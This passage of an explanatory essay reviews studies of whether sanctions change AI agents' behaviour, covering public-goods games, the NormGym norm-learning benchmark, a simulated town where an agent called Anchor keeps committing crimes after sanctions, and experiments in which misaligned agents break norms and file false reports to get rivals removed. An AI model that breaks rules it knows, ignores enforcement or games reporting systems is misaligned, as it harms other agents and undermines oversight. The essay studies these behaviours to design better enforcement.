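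A sanction need not both inform and penalise. A notice on the wall would give the information without a penalty, while an unexplained loss of parcels would penalise the van without telling it what it had done wrong. Let b be the probability the van assigns to receiving the penalty if it overstays, L how far the penalty would set back the van's own goals, and G what the van gains by overstaying. An instrumental van leaves on time if bL is greater than G. Information works by raising b, but if L is zero, the van will overstay however much it knows. A van that already wants to follow local rules needs only to find out what they are.

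*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible sanctions for AI agents, including lower scores, the loss of tools or shared memory, and exclusion from dealings with other agents. Whether a sanction counts as a loss depends on the agent. For example, taking away a tool gives an agent an incentive only if the agent has a use for that tool.

### Berries and taboos

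Early experiments used reinforcement learning, so penalties directly changed how the agents behaved. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues put such agents in a simulated landscape where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble learning which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave the agents more practice in enforcing rules.

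In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that could see every sanction in their group. Each agent learned from these sanctions to predict which behaviour the group would approve or disapprove of, which resembles forming what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. Social norms emerged, and under some conditions they benefited the group. But the researchers had also given each agent a motive to punish what the group punished, so the agents only had to learn from sanctions what to enforce.

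### Language models in public-goods games

Language models have already learned a great deal about norms from their training text. A penalty in a game usually doesn't change the model itself, so it can affect later moves only if the penalty appears in the model's input.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

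In this game, it takes fewer tokens to encourage contributions through punishment than through rewards. If all seven copies join the group with sanctions, a contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so a copy gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. Six punishment tokens, one from each of the others, would take away 18 and cancel the gain. To match that gain with rewards, the others would have to give each full contributor 16 tokens in every round.

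Even so, every model rewarded more than it punished, giving between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward, while people in a similar earlier experiment gave 1.66. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did, but punished only about once for every seventeen rewards, so fear of punishment probably had little effect on their contributions. The option to sanction was also not enough to produce cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens.

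The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and often explained that keeping its tokens would earn it more. An agent that reasons this way also has a reason not to pay to punish others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that the reasoning model o1 punished uncooperative players less than GPT-4o did, especially when the victim was someone else.

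*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without punishment in six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the more generous players. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

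The models may not have known that sanctions were coming, so this result is weaker evidence that sanctions don't work on language models than it looks. The prompts that Teo published for the contribution stage do not mention punishment, and the history they give lists earlier contributions and earnings but no penalties. A player that doesn't know a low contribution can be penalized has no reason to contribute more. The models also kept their contributions steady or raised them in games without punishment, where people gradually contribute less, so the models may respond little to experience of any kind.

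All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones. More recent work suggests that instructions matter a great deal. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapted Fehr and Gächter's game for four language-model players, who could punish one another at their own expense. When instructed to maximise their final earnings, the players contributed almost nothing. If all four follow this instruction, none will pay to punish another in the last period, so a threat to do so is not credible.

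Agents also seem reluctant to choose this kind of punishment when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in three simulated environments. Across 30 runs, they proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by the system or an overseer. They never proposed that an agent give up something of its own to punish another. Central enforcement avoids second-order free riding, but it requires an overseer that the agents can rely on.

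### Working out a norm from red crosses

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newcomer can work out an unfamiliar norm from other agents' behaviour and from sanctions. The newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café or a bank, laid out as a grid. It has to reach a target, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. Five to nine other agents are there on their own errands, and a hidden norm applies to everyone.

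Li and colleagues wrote fifty arbitrary norms, so that a model could not simply recall them. For example, one norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, another forbids moving on odd-numbered turns, and a third requires the queue to zigzag. An agent can break the norm, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks the agent for one turn.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. The other agents follow scripts, and at least one of them ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At every step, the newcomer makes a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. It then uses its final guess on six test visits, three in the same place and three in a new one. On each visit, the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both parts of its errand without breaking the norm.

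| | Successful visits, same place | Successful visits, new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Better of two reinforcement-learning agents | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best attempt at each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

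The last row overstates how well a typical person would do, because about four people tried each norm and the figure counts only the best attempt. It does show that the tasks are possible.

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol separate the effect of information from the effect of incentives. In both cases, the instructions said that the model would lose 20 points for a violation and earn 10 for each part of the errand. Telling the model the norm eliminated about five-sixths of its failures in the familiar place, so it had mostly failed because it had not worked out how to comply, not because it was unwilling.

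An agent that already wants to comply may therefore gain more from a complaint such as "The queue starts on the left" than from a bigger penalty. (Few complaints are as precise as the rule that Li and colleagues gave the model, though.)

The reinforcement-learning agents had the opposite problem. Li and colleagues trained them on each norm for a million steps, both with and without penalties for violations and collisions. Without penalties, the simpler agent always finished its errand in the familiar place, but only 6.7 per cent of its visits were free of violations. With penalties, that share rose only to 8.0 per cent, while its score for completing errands fell from 100 to 10.7 per cent. It spent more than half its turns waiting, and on about a fifth of visits it only waited. A van that could detect the others' objections but not the reason for them might likewise stay in its depot.

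The language models' guesses improved quickly in the first fifty steps and then hardly at all, although the models went on breaking the norm and receiving crosses. They improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after the model saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times and never received a cross for it. The model changed its guess only when it received a cross itself.

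Agents may learn more from a penalty when they suffer it themselves, but the models also had better information about their own violations. A model received a line of text when it got a cross, and its memory included several of its older violations. Other agents' crosses appeared only in the picture of the scene. To find out whether suffering the penalty matters, researchers would have to show the models every agent's crosses in the same way.

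### The agent that received 54 sanctions

An agent that knows the rules and breaks them anyway is the opposite of a willing newcomer. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town with ten agents that could offend in this way. All ten ran on the same Grok language model, but each had its own written profile. They could move, talk, work, vote, and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Crime earned them money or Influence, a quantity that raised an agent's pay.

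Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and a proven report led to a sanction. In the witness version, the chance of proving a report was based on police figures for New South Wales, such as 30 per cent for a punch and 49 per cent for intimidation. In the record version, a signed log of every action proved any report that matched a real crime. The agents' instructions described how enforcement worked.

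Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the study that gave deterrence its best chance. Agents could file a report from anywhere in the town, and each version was run five times for two simulated days. The agents received 57 sanctions in total. After 49 of these, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, typically within about an hour. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before the end of a run, when the offender had little time left to reoffend.

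One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned "physical confrontations". An earlier study in the same town, in which agents could report crimes only at the police station, also included a version without enforcement. The table gives total crimes over five runs:

| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
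| **Reports at the police station only (three days)** | | |
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Witness version | 249 | 18 |
| Record version | 251 | 9 |
| **Reports from anywhere (two days)** | | |
| Witness version | 126 | 28 |
| Record version | 107 | 11 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there was enforcement, and fewest when proof was certain. They can't have learned this from being punished, since in the second study they received only three sanctions between them. The warning in their instructions is a more likely cause. In the record version, the warning was that "a reported crime is always proven", but in the witness version it was only that it "may be proven". The number of crimes varied a lot from run to run, though, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

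Anchor committed more crimes with enforcement than without it. Some of these crimes were against agents that had reported it. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict rather than a loss. The L in the earlier condition may therefore have been zero or even negative for Anchor, because the sanction gave it more of what it was instructed to seek in its profile.

However, the penalty may also have been too small. An act of intimidation gained 80 Influence, and an offender lost 210 if a report was proven. But the others reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 when proof was certain and about 34 in the witness version. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore have kept intimidating people too. Even with certain proof, it would have stopped only if the others had reported more than 38 per cent of its crimes.

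Another test makes it less likely that agents were offending for the sake of Influence. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. It should have fallen more consistently if Influence had been the motive. Anchor's profile explains its behaviour better than the size of the penalty does.

The researchers also tried making the four crimes impossible. No crimes then occurred, although there were 37 attempts in the first of the two studies, 36 of them by Anchor. Prevention works whatever an agent's goals are, as the winch at the bay would. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had designed the system that refused the crimes, so they had an interest in this result, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

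### Enforcement that agents can exploit

Anchor was one troublemaker among ten. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied groups in which half the agents were misaligned, meaning that their training or instructions disposed them to break norms. The agents competed in three simulated environments:

- **Marketing:** Agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of simulated users. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards.
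- **Chatbots:** Pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing:** Agents share a lake whose fish can run out. The norms come from a United Nations code for fisheries.

Most of the experiments used the model Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the misaligned agents were trained to give bad advice and write insecure code, tasks unrelated to the three environments. Others were told to win at all costs, in three increasingly explicit versions of the instruction. Agents could report violations to the platform, which could remove an offender for the rest of the game.

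The agents' instructions included the norms and told them to comply. Even so, the agents with harmful training broke the norms much more often than agents with similar but harmless training. Unlike the newcomers in NormGym, they had the information they needed but lacked enough of a reason to comply.

The simplest enforcement mechanism removed any agent that another agent reported. Misaligned agents exploited it to gain an advantage over competitors, although their training had not covered enforcement. When the misaligned agents were those with harmful training, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments.

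Ye and Steinhardt compared this mechanism with four others. The table shows each mechanism's average score over eight runs for picking out agents with harmful training. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small language model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
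| Check, and remove the reporter if the report is wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weight by record, with growing penalties for wrong reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The two best mechanisms in this table judge an agent by its record over time and not by a single report. In the simpler of the two, an agent with v correct reports and f wrong ones has a reliability of

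(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts with a reliability of 2/3. The platform adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported an agent, and checks the accusation once the total reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, while a report from an agent with a poor record needs support from others.

The other mechanism also makes penalties grow with repeated misbehaviour. It replaces f in the formula with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how severe the penalties are. If k is 3, an agent's reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one wrong report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. An honest agent can recover from a mistake, since three correct reports would raise its reliability from 0.33 to 0.56. Wrong reports reduce an agent's influence on what happens to others, but they never remove the agent.

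By contrast, the third mechanism in the table treats an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse. It did worse than chance among the chatbots, but it was the best mechanism in several tests where agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system. The mechanism with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent, so it would be the best choice for a platform that does not know what kind of agents it will face.

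These scores show which agents each mechanism removed, but not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Removal, like the refusal of crimes in the simulated town, works even on an agent that does not care about it. In the fishing environment, the agents with harmful training mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

### Memory, acting and character

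These experiments suggest that a sanction changes what an agent does only if it is relevant to one of the agent's aims. Newcomers in NormGym had instructions that made avoiding violations one of their aims, so they could learn something useful from a cross. Anchor's profile gave it a reason to welcome trouble. But sanctions may have failed for other reasons.

An agent might forget that it has been punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, like Ye and Steinhardt, let their agents see only the last five rounds, so the agents could lose track of earlier penalties. Forgetting doesn't explain Anchor's behavior well, however, because Anchor usually offended again within about an hour and referred to the reports against it in its written reasoning. Researchers could test whether forgetting matters by showing the agent a full list of the sanctions against it before each decision.

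Agents can also fail to adjust when enforcement stops working. In a further study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the organisation that ran the town's records was dishonest, and none of the agents' 42 complaints led to a sanction. Agents from the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the crimes against them rose only from 11 to 21. Perhaps they did not notice that complaining was useless, but people also protest when they expect no result, so this is not clear evidence of a poor memory.

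Another possibility is that the models were playing a part. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not count Anchor's crimes as a failure of the model's training, because they were moves in a game. In stories, a brawler seldom reforms after a fine, so a model that treats the town as a story may keep offending after a fine. Acting could also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite the experiment *Law in Silico*, in which simulated crime fell when agents thought punishments were more severe. The models may have cared about the punishments or may have been predicting what a person would do.

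Acting explains the results of NormGym less easily, because the models did much better once they knew the rule. It may also make little practical difference to the other vans whether a van is aggressive or only playing an aggressive courier, since it blocks the queue either way. The difference would matter if the model stopped playing the part once it believed the consequences were real, and nobody can tell from a simulated town alone whether it would.

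The most plausible alternative is that Anchor's profile fixed its actions as well as its goals. If conflict was its goal, keeping it away from the other agents might have changed its behaviour, because it would have had nobody to fight. If the profile instead made it punch and intimidate whoever was nearby, it would have started again as soon as it came back. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by letting Anchor create conflict peacefully, such as in a public debate, and removing it from the debate whenever it hit someone.

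In either case, the profile is text that somebody wrote and can change. If a van at the bay had instructions like Anchor's, taking parcels from it might achieve nothing, but fining its owner could lead the owner to rewrite the instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. A sanction that doesn't directly change the van's behaviour can still work if it reaches someone who minds the loss and can change what the van does.
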